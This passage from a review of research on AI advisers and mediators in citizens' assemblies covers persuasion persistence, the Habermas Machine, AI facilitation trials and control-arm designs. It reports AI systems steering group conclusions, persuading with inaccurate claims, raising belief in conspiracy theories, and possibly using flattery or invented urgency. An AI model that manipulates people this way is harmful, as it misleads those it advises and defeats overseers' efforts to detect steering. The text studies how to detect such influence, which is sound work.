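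*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that Costello and colleagues applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September 2026 and still report a fall in belief of about 20 percent that remained after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, but it may not be typical.

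Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 2025) had AI models argue for positions on political issues with British adults, and followed up some of the conversations a month later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders and waited longer to follow up. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made people feel warmer towards their political opponents. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether reflecting with an AI makes people humbler about what they know.

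| Study | What the AI changed | Time to follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact* | Feelings about political opponents | 1 week | About 21% |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | No detectable decline |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | No significant decline |
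| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these studies, AI moved opinion by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 at the follow-up. Human persuaders moved it by 7.3 points and then 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's influence did not fade faster than human influence, so a pause may be no better at removing AI's influence than at removing a person's.

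The studies differ too much to show why some changes last. One plausible reason is that everyday life counteracts some changes more than others. People who have warmed to the other party go home to the same news and friends, but someone who has learned why a conspiracy theory is wrong may never hear it defended again. Few members of an assembly will hear much about digital settlers during a month at home, so their opinions about them may fade less than ordinary political opinions.

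The closest evidence about moral questions comes from a small experiment in Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of the acts for which it had argued for leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, the average among 26 people rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chat and was 4.7 at the follow-up.

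Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. This tendency could explain the effect, but Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled it out.

### Why a pause still needs a comparison group

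Opinions can also change during a pause for reasons unrelated to the adviser. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology either talked to an AI that corrected them, read an accurate textbook passage, or chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower on a 100-point scale in the group corrected by the AI than in the neutral group. After two months, the gap was 20.8 points.

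*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reanalyses the data and finds that the AI's correction wore off less than the drop of almost 16 points in its measured effect suggests. Belief in the corrected group rose by only 6 points. The other 10 points came from the neutral group, where belief fell without any correction. Part of that fall may be a statistical effect, because the researchers picked each person's most strongly held misconception, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time.

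Repeating a question can itself change the answers. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) followed people in the United States, India and Singapore to see whether help with fact-checking made them better at it later. The American results first suggested a lasting benefit, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for people seeing the same items twice.

An assembly with an unassisted panel should therefore give it the same pause and the same three ballots as the assisted panel. If support falls by 3 points on both panels during the four-week pause, that is not evidence that the adviser's influence was fading.

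### A shift that partly fades

Suppose that the adviser alone caused the 10-point shift in the settlement example, and that 30 percent of it fades with a half-life of seven days. The remaining 70 percent is permanent. After *t* days, the shift still standing is:

7 + 3 × 0.5^(*t*/7)

This gives 8.5 points after one week, 7.75 after two and about 7.2 after four. Another four weeks would remove less than 0.2 points, so in this case there is little reason to wait longer than a month.

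Investigators would not know the formula in advance and could not work it out from one follow-up. A shift that faded completely, with a half-life of 59 days, would also be 7.2 points after four weeks. After a year it would be about 0.1, whereas the first shift would still be 7. To tell the two shifts apart, the assembly would have to ask its members again months after the vote.

Random variation in members' answers makes fading harder to detect. If answers typically vary by 15 points from one ballot to the next, the average change for a panel of 100 has a margin of error of about 3 points. The fading over four weeks is 2.8 points, so it could easily go undetected in a panel of that size.

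### Why persistence does not justify a change

If the assisted panel's support falls clearly more during the pause than the unassisted panel's, part of the adviser's influence depended on its presence or on the mood it created. That drop is a reason to check the transcripts for flattery or false urgency. It doesn't prove that the adviser steered the panel, because people also forget good arguments. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* found that misconceptions partly came back even though the AI's corrections were right.

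Persistence doesn't show whether a change was justified either. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the side the chatbot argued depended on the participant's first rating, not on the merits of the case. Both the lenient and the strict shifts persisted two weeks later. A pause would have screened out none of them, even if some had made people's judgments worse.

False claims are a particular problem because people often don't notice them. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong.

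Correction can reverse a change in belief when waiting would not. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI raised people's belief in conspiracy theories they had been unsure about, and a later correction reversed the effect. An assembly could likewise have human fact-checkers review the adviser's statements during the pause and send members a list of errors. If a random half of the members got the list a week before the rest, organisers could see how much of the shift in members' views depended on those errors. The fact-checkers would miss any objection the adviser left out unless they also looked for omissions.

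### When the decision is urgent

Waiting is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a week's pause prevents a serious mistake in one decision out of twenty, after subtracting any decisions it makes worse. If a mistake does 100 times as much harm as a week's delay, the pause prevents, on average, five times as much harm as the delay causes. If a mistake does only ten times as much harm, the pause prevents half as much as the delay causes, and the assembly should go ahead without waiting.

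For digital settlement, a month's delay does very little harm unless a rival might launch first. In that case, a pause works only if the rival pauses too. But an adviser seeking quick approval would have good reason to mention such a rival, so someone else should confirm that a deadline is real. The assembly should also decide in advance what would justify skipping the pause.

If a decision can be undone, the assembly can act at once and let the measure lapse unless members confirm it after the cooling-off period. This won't work for a launch that can't be reversed. If such a decision can't wait a month, members could wait overnight, which may be enough to calm anger but would do little about slower influences. If an influence has a half-life of seven days, one night removes only about 0.3 of the 3 points that would eventually fade.

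## Experiments with AI and human mediators

An AI adviser can influence an assembly without arguing for anything, by drafting the statement that members vote on or deciding who speaks next. Human mediators and facilitators have the same power. Several experiments compare groups that have an AI in this role with groups that have a human or nobody, so they may show how assisted and unassisted panels differ.

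Tessler, Bakker and colleagues began this line of work with *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to each other. They deal only with the machine, in the following steps:

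1. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The machine counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election and uses the result to choose which drafts to show.
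5. Members rank these drafts themselves. The winner goes back to them, and each writes a private critique of it.
6. The machine drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques. Members rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, members of the same team explain that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

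Everyone has an equal vote in the election, but the language model writes the options. Suppose it drafts three statements about digital settlers: permit settlement now, wait until someone can recall the settlers, or forbid settlement. Two of the five members prefer the drafts in that order. One puts waiting first, permitting second and forbidding last. The other two put forbidding first, waiting second and permitting last. Waiting beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so it wins. Without the waiting draft, permitting settlement now would have beaten forbidding it by three votes to two.

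Members can ask for a missing option in their critiques, but only if they think of it themselves.

### Approval, division and minority views

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The others saw one statement by the machine and one by the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view.

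The machine also seemed to leave groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Among 1,692 people in the main experiments, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three samples, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

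Another 372 people, whom the researchers recruited separately, read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements. Their groups ended up no less divided than before. This is the closest the study came to an unassisted baseline, but these people had no discussion and no mediator. The result shows that reading other people's opinions is not enough to bring a group together, but it leaves open whether the machine does this better than a conversation would. In the mediated groups, views converged in a similar way in rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the process of mediation may matter more than who mediates.

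In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each statement on a scale between the two sides. They estimated that the AI's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to the minority's size. Revised statements gave them 0.36, probably because people in the minority used their critiques to win concessions. Yet members' own views tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

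In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population used the machine in three weekly one-hour sessions. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, although it had no expert witnesses. Every group considered the same nine questions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change.

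Tessler and colleagues checked whether political bias in the machine could explain these shifts. Groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side did not move significantly further towards agreeing, which is some evidence against a simple bias. But the test did not examine the reasons included in the statements. If the machine regularly left out a good argument for prison, every group would miss it and many might move in the same direction. No similar assembly considered the nine questions without the machine, so nobody knows how much of the 15-point rise on prisons the machine caused.

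### What the human mediators could not do

The human mediators whose statements were less preferred than the AI's were ordinary participants picked at random, not professionals. They received some training in writing group statements and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. They wrote one statement from a set of written opinions and received no critiques to help them improve it, whereas a good mediator asks people what they mean, tries out a proposal and comes back with a better one.

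In the main experiments, members preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one 64 to 68 percent of the time, a wider margin than the machine had over the human mediators. Members might have preferred the revision partly because they wanted to feel that their critiques had been worthwhile. However, in a further experiment with 245 people, members preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions that ignored them. Human mediators might have benefited just as much from the same feedback.

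The machine also wrote longer statements than the human mediators, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

The 56 percent means only that an AI wrote first drafts in a few seconds that were somewhat more popular than those that briefly trained amateurs took several minutes to write. This is impressive for a system built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and a current model might win by much more. A bigger model isn't necessarily a better mediator, though, since the specially trained Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions. The experiment did not test whether AI mediates better than an experienced professional.

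Amateur mediators are sometimes the right comparison for AI. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that American meeting facilitators typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, so many committees will never have one. The 56 percent result is useful to a committee that would otherwise ask one of its own members to write the summary. It is much less informative about what citizens' assemblies, which already employ trained facilitators, would gain or lose by switching to AI.

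### Effects on the discussion

Later experiments let people talk to each other. Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. The facts each member received favoured one city, but all the facts together favoured another, so a group had to pool its knowledge to find the right answer. Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw only a message encouraging them to share information. The rest had either GPT-4o or a sixth participant as a facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had the same basic instructions and knew nothing about the cities.

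Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI was also better at drawing people into the discussion, addressing a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. But the extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The right city was chosen by 23 percent of groups with the AI, 30 percent of groups with a human facilitator and 31 percent of groups with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

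Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a much better result with a similar puzzle about hiring. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups of three (33 percent) chose the best candidate. With GPT-5 as a facilitator, 52 of 92 groups did (57 percent). The AI did not know the answer either. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It also decided when to speak, whereas the AI in the earlier experiment posted every 90 seconds.

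The newer model and better timing may explain the improvement, but the scoring differed too. Alsobay and colleagues scored each group by its majority's choice, while Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Their groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from winning over a last dissenter in groups whose majority already had the right answer. Córdova and colleagues used no human facilitators because they wanted to know whether AI helps groups that would otherwise have no facilitator.

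An AI can also contribute arguments to a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments on ArgumentBot, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether to use AI in healthcare. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model checked which arguments the group had not yet mentioned, and the bot raised one of them at random.

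In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised 16.2 different arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The overall effect was smaller in the second experiment. Participation did not become more balanced in either experiment. In the second, people in most of the groups with the bot felt that the discussion represented their own views and other people's less well. Perhaps the bot reminded them how much they had left out, or they resented the interruption. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments.

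ArgumentBot chooses its next argument at random, which is a useful safeguard against steering. It cannot pick whichever argument best supports its conclusion, as the attacker's AI did in Christiano's example, although a slanted list would still slant the discussion. A human moderator with the same list might have done just as well, but Vuk and colleagues did not include one.

When these experiments include human mediators, the mediators are usually novices. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people played an online seller in an angry dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. The mediator was GPT-5, a paid online worker or nobody. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did, but there was only weak evidence that it helped the two sides find better deals. *Impacts of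 Human and AI Moderation on Democratic Listening Online* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk by Shota Gelovani about 40 online discussions of climate change. Human and AI moderators both somewhat improved how well people listened to each other, and the AI did very slightly better.

The largest recent test of facilitation styles used only AI facilitators. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) first wrote expert instructions for an AI facilitator and tried them on 144 teams of three. Each team discussed a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity. An AI system then analyzed most of the transcripts, along with participants' feedback, and derived 53 new rules, such as staying silent while a conversation is moving quickly. The researchers tried these rules on 154 new teams.

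With the learned rules, the facilitator spoke about 25 percent less often and participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60). Teams reached a valid deal in 76.8 percent of negotiations, down from 84.6 percent, and agreed on a charity in 83.8 percent of cases, down from 88.2 percent. Either drop could be chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a real loss, so Liu and colleagues are a little generous in concluding that the new version preserved task results. The researchers also did not assign teams to the two versions at random, and the second set of participants began with lower expectations of AI.

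### Effects on the conclusion

The experiments measure whether people approve of the process or its product, whether they agree with each other, how good the discussion is, and what they conclude. What people conclude matters most for a baseline. Suppose an AI-mediated panel and a human-mediated panel both vote unanimously, and members of both rate their discussion nine out of ten. If one panel voted to permit digital settlement and the other to forbid it, the first three measures would show no difference.

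*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that this can happen, though on a small scale. In the main experiment, 225 groups of three divided money among charities, and the results determined real donations. Each group completed three rounds, with a different set of charities and five minutes of discussion in each. One round had an AI that mainly summarised, another had an AI that asked questions and tried to prevent common failures of group discussion, and the remaining round had no facilitator.

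The AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed by the end, but participants still preferred having it. Many thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although it did not make people's shares of the conversation more equal. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller with the AI that asked questions and 3.8 points smaller with the one that summarised. In the transcripts, the AI often restated the splits that members proposed, which may have contributed to this difference by making an unusual proposal seem more reasonable or turning it into a starting point for everyone else.

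Parisi and colleagues call this steering, but part of the shift may have come from the AI helping groups by repeating good proposals they had overlooked. They had not planned this analysis as a main test, so the result needs repeating. It is still a good example of an influence that measuring participants' satisfaction or agreement would not have revealed.

A Finnish experiment comes closest to comparing automated with human moderation on real political questions. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in person with human moderators, online with human moderators, or online with an automated moderator. Everyone received briefing materials and could question experts. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, reports that support for legalising cannabis rose in all three arms and support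 for scrapping the excise duty on diesel fell. The size of the changes differed only slightly between arms.

This result is reassuring about automated moderation. The two online arms are the best comparison, because the in-person arm differs in much more than its moderator. But the result may not carry over to the Habermas Machine, because a moderator that manages a meeting has less influence over what people think than an adviser that supplies arguments or drafts their conclusions.

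The table sorts the main results by type of outcome. A dash means that the main results include no comparison between arms.

| Study | Arms | Approval | Agreement | Discussion | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | AI, amateur mediator | AI preferred, 56% to 44% | No clear difference | – | – |
| Alsobay and colleagues | AI, amateur facilitator, message, none | Similar | – | More facts with AI | No significant difference in correct answers |
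| Córdova and colleagues | AI, none | – | Higher with AI | More exchange of private facts when the AI addressed the whole group | More correct answers with AI |
| Vuk and colleagues | AI, none | Lower with AI in one experiment | – | More arguments with AI | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Two AI facilitators | Similar | No significant difference | Less friction with learned rules | Same small shift in opinion |
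| Parisi and colleagues | AI, none | AI preferred | No significant difference | Participation no more equal | Shifts of up to 5.5 points |
| Herne and Grönlund | Automated moderator, human moderators | Similar | Less polarised in all arms | Learning in all arms | Same direction, slightly different sizes |

Two of the studies that compare conclusions used puzzles with a correct answer, so, like the Wason card puzzle, they provide little evidence about contested moral questions. Liu and colleagues compared one AI with another. The remaining two studies compare what groups concluded about a contested question with and without an AI or automated facilitator, and only the Finnish one had human moderators. No published trial appears to have tested whether groups reach different conclusions with an AI that drafts their conclusions than with an experienced human mediator.

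### Agreement on a text and mutual understanding

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods who make policy by exchanging messages with the machine. He doubts that this counts as deliberation. People who argue face to face may get upset, and their reactions can reveal what they care about and why. A machine that finds wording everyone can accept may not help people understand each other any better.

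Sætra points out that Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with those who disagreed with them. Two people can approve the sentence "settlement should wait until it is safe" while one expects to wait five years and the other hopes settlement will never happen. Both would give the sentence a high approval score without having learned what the other wanted. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they assume machines are neutral.

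Other objections concern the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, so the Habermas Machine departs from the theory it is named after by maximising endorsement. The same paper cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, voting method and target already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. People can also approve a text without having practised the deliberative skills that DemocracyNext wants assemblies to build.

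Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They accept that people who deal only with the machine lose body language and the chance to form relationships, and they recommend using it as one part of a larger process. They also argue that people can endorse a group statement without giving up their own views, since the statement can describe a disagreement and people may endorse it because they think it does so fairly. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the machine can produce only bland compromises, but it does not address Sætra's complaint that nobody checked whether people understood each other better.

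Tessler and colleagues' main defence of the machine is that it could include far more people than a conventional assembly can. The experiments used groups of up to five, but the researchers think newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes a US public consultation on allocating donated kidneys that led to a widely praised system but took 20 years. A faster process could have helped patients much sooner, even if the people consulted never met.

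The same paper argues that designers can also make the machine fair in ways that outsiders can inspect. The rule for combining rankings is explicit, and designers could change it to give minorities more weight. This is an advantage over a human mediator, who may favour one side without knowing it. But the example of the digital settlers shows that a fair voting rule offers little protection against a missing draft. This problem gets worse at scale. A hundred human mediators would probably overlook different options, and some groups would think of options that others missed. A single machine could overlook the same option in every group, and the groups' agreement would then look like strong evidence that they had found the right answer.

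## Degrees of assistance and weaker models as comparison conditions

Most experiments with AI mediators and facilitators compare one version of the AI with one or two alternatives. These experiments can show that the AI changed something, but an adviser does several things at once. It makes people stop and think, responds to what they say, gives them facts and arguments, and may argue unusually well. If the assisted panel finishes two points above the unassisted one on the question about digital settlers, any of these could be the reason.

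Graded assistance separates them. It is a series of arms that runs from no AI to the strongest adviser, with each arm adding one thing to the arm before. The assembly might use five:

1. Members get no aid.
2. They fill in a printed worksheet, which asks what they think, what they know and what they only assume, and how an opponent would argue.
3. An AI asks them the same questions and follows up on their answers, but supplies no facts or arguments.
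4. A weaker adviser answers questions, argues and recommends.
5. The strongest adviser does the same, under the same instructions.

The table shows what each step isolates and gives two invented sets of results, each adding up to a two-point rise.

| Step | What it isolates | Rise, case A | Rise, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid to worksheet | Stopping to think about set questions | 1.4 | 0.1 |
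| Worksheet to questioning AI | Questions that respond to the person | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Questioning AI to weaker adviser | Facts, arguments and recommendations | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weaker to strongest adviser | Greater ability | 0.1 | 1.4 |

An experiment with only the top and bottom arms would find the same two results in cases A and B. In case A, the assembly could get most of the effect from photocopied handouts. In case B, most of the movement comes from something only the strongest adviser can do, so investigators should examine that for steering or unusually good advice.

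Each step between conditions isolates the effect of one change only if everything else stays the same. For example, the AI that asks questions should run on the weaker model, because otherwise the step from questions to advice would also change the model. An AI that drafts a group's conclusions, as the Habermas Machine does, needs a separate condition.

The drawback is that the full series needs many more participants. Detecting a step of half a point takes about 16 times as many people per arm as detecting a gap of two points, and using five arms instead of two raises the total to about 40 times as many. No citizens' assembly could recruit on that scale. Researchers could instead run the full series online with practice questions, then use only the two or three most informative arms in an assembly.

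### Reflection with and without AI

The best evidence about lower levels of assistance comes from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, by Haiwen Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT. The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

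For the next seven minutes, people watched an irrelevant video, wrote down their thoughts on three printed questions, or discussed the same questions with a chatbot. They then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without AI, in groups of three who had all done the same activity.

Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how well speakers justify their claims, treat counterarguments and look for common ground. Groups that had reflected with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62 percent of them scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. The writing and video groups did not differ detectably, so the benefit seems to have come from the dialogue rather than from stopping to think. The benefit was concentrated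 in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

People who answered the worksheet's written questions did, however, rate their own understanding of the policy lower than people in either of the other arms. They also took slightly more extreme positions than people who watched the video, as Mercier and Sperber's account of solitary reasoning would predict. Researchers who compared only the chatbot with the worksheet might have concluded that AI makes people feel better informed. The video arm shows that the worksheet made people feel less informed and the chatbot changed little.

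However, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to raise a competing consideration as well as ask questions. For example, it told one opponent of facial recognition that supporters might see the technology as a necessary tradeoff for public safety. When people asked it for facts, it suggested a search, and more people in this arm looked things up. Moving from the worksheet to the chatbot therefore adds some arguments and information, which a purer test of questioning would exclude.

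The quality scores also depend on an AI judge. Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the transcripts, and it may give higher scores to the kind of balanced phrasing that its own questions encourage. Li and colleagues rescored the messages with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that largely the same groups did well, but Google makes both models. They also had people score 108 of the 10,486 messages. The human and AI totals had a correlation of 0.70, which is respectable for such a subjective measure. However, the check covered only 36 messages from each arm, too few to show whether the AI judge scored the chatbot groups in particular too highly. Human raters who scored whole discussions without knowing the arm could settle this.

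### Equal movement and steering

Participants rated their agreement with the policy on a seven-point scale before the seven-minute activity, after it, and again after the discussion.

| Change of opinion | Chatbot | Worksheet | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement by the end | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

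The video was unrelated to the policy, but 17.4 percent of the people who watched it changed their rating, which is roughly how much answers vary when researchers ask the same question twice. The worksheet raised that share by 5.6 percentage points, and the chatbot raised it by a further 7.1. If researchers had compared only the chatbot and the video, they would have attributed all 12.7 points to the AI.

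By the end, participants' views had moved by almost the same amount in all three arms. Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants". Similar amounts of movement do not establish this, because the views could have moved in different directions. If everyone on one panel moved one point towards support and everyone on another moved one point towards opposition, both panels would average one point of movement, but their average views would have shifted two points relative to each other.

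Other results in the same experiment are more reassuring. The direction of change did not differ between arms. On average, people moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and against the Medicaid rule, and hardly at all on broadcasting. Final positions were also about equally extreme in every arm, which is evidence against the possibility that a chatbot pushed supporters and opponents apart by flattering both.

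Even so, some steering could have gone unnoticed, because help in one direction can cancel steering in the other. The final ratings also came after ten minutes of discussion with other people, which may have undone some of the chatbot's effect. If an assembly voted straight after consulting its adviser, the relevant figures would be 0.42 and 0.24, but these don't show whether the extra movement was an improvement.

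At most, the experiment supports the conclusion that a chatbot told to stay neutral and reply in two or three sentences probably did not shift average opinion much on these three policies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully neutral AI could subtly steer people. An AI adviser that makes recommendations has far more opportunity to do so.

### Controls for contact with AI

A questioning chatbot might change people simply because they enjoy talking to an AI or because it tidies up their writing. Experiments at Stanford University included arms to test this. In *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from October 2025, José Ramón Enríquez reports two experiments with 5,000 people in total. The first concerned gun regulation and mental illness. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a matching design with five arms:

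- A Socratic chatbot asked open questions about people's reasons and gave no opinions.
- People wrote a paragraph in support of their view, without AI.
- A chatbot helped them to notice and manage their feelings about the issue.
- A chatbot corrected their grammar and style but said nothing about their argument.
- People waited for two minutes.

A chatbot that only corrects grammar serves as a placebo. It lets people interact with an AI and write clearer sentences, but doesn't help them think. A waiting period controls for the passage of time.

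Socratic dialogue moderated people with extreme positions more than the written paragraph, the emotional help or the grammar correction did. The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. Extreme participants again became more moderate, and they also gave more money across party lines. The effect was largest for abortion. A month later, it had lasted in some respects but not others.

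The grammar arm makes it unlikely that contact with AI alone explains the result. The comparison with the written paragraph is harder to interpret because the two conditions differ in their questions as well as in the use of AI. The paragraph instructions, as Braley describes them, ask people to support their own view, whereas the chatbot asked them to examine it. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both arms the same questions.

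Moderation isn't an improvement on every issue, because an extreme position can be the right one, as opposition to slavery was in Aristotle's Athens. In the Stanford experiments, the people who moderated most had little confidence in their views at the start, were easily swayed by political leaders and rarely talked to the other party. They may have been open to reasons they had never heard, or just easy to influence. Enríquez found that people felt equally in control in every arm and suggests that the chatbot preserved their autonomy. This is weak evidence, because people often don't notice when they have been steered.

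### When more help is not more of the same

When experimental arms are ordered by degree of assistance, their effects need not increase in the same order. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began inside the British government, describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. Participants made several small decisions in one of four conditions: with no AI, with an AI they could choose to consult, with an AI they had to message before answering, or with an AI they had to message but which encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. All three AI arms used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

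The last two arms are well matched because they differ only in whether the AI gave answers. Their results depended on the task. In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Without AI, people who had already paid £300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel than people who had paid a £30 deposit, although neither group could get the money back. The AI that gave answers cut this gap to 16 points. The AI that encouraged reflection did not change it significantly.

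The pattern reversed on the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. Without AI, the share of people who approved of diverting the train differed from the share who approved of pushing a man in front of it by about 71 percentage points. The reflective AI reduced this gap to about 56 points, while the AI that gave answers had no significant effect. BIT suggests that reflection led people to notice the similarities between the cases. But greater consistency isn't necessarily better judgment, because many philosophers think the cases are morally different.

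More direct help could also make decisions worse. In a choice of magazine subscriptions, adding a pointless third option cut the share of people who chose the cheap option by about 10 percentage points without AI and about 30 with the AI that gave answers. BIT does not know exactly why. One possible cause, seen in user testing, is that the model could identify the trick and then recommend the option the trick was designed to sell.

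BIT then removed the AI and gave everyone two similar tasks, about a gym membership and a cinema ticket. Results did not differ significantly between the arms. A few minutes of advice had apparently neither taught people to avoid the errors nor made them more prone to them, though this is little evidence about the effects of years of use.

The experiment also shows how uneven dropout can distort a graded series. The AI arms took longer, and more people dropped out of them. Among those without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with 83 percent of those who could choose to use it, 70 percent of those who had to use the AI that gave answers, and 65 percent of those with the reflective AI. People who finished were younger than those who left, and they probably differed in ways that BIT did not measure. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, accounting for the people who left could shrink or even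 reverse several of its results. An assembly should make every arm equally long and tiring, even if that means giving the unassisted panel a filler task.

### Weaker models as advisers

The upper steps of the series require a weaker adviser to compare with the strongest one. Researchers became interested in such pairings because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult. People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. The judges were right more often when two strong models argued opposite sides than when one strong model argued for an assigned answer, which might be wrong.

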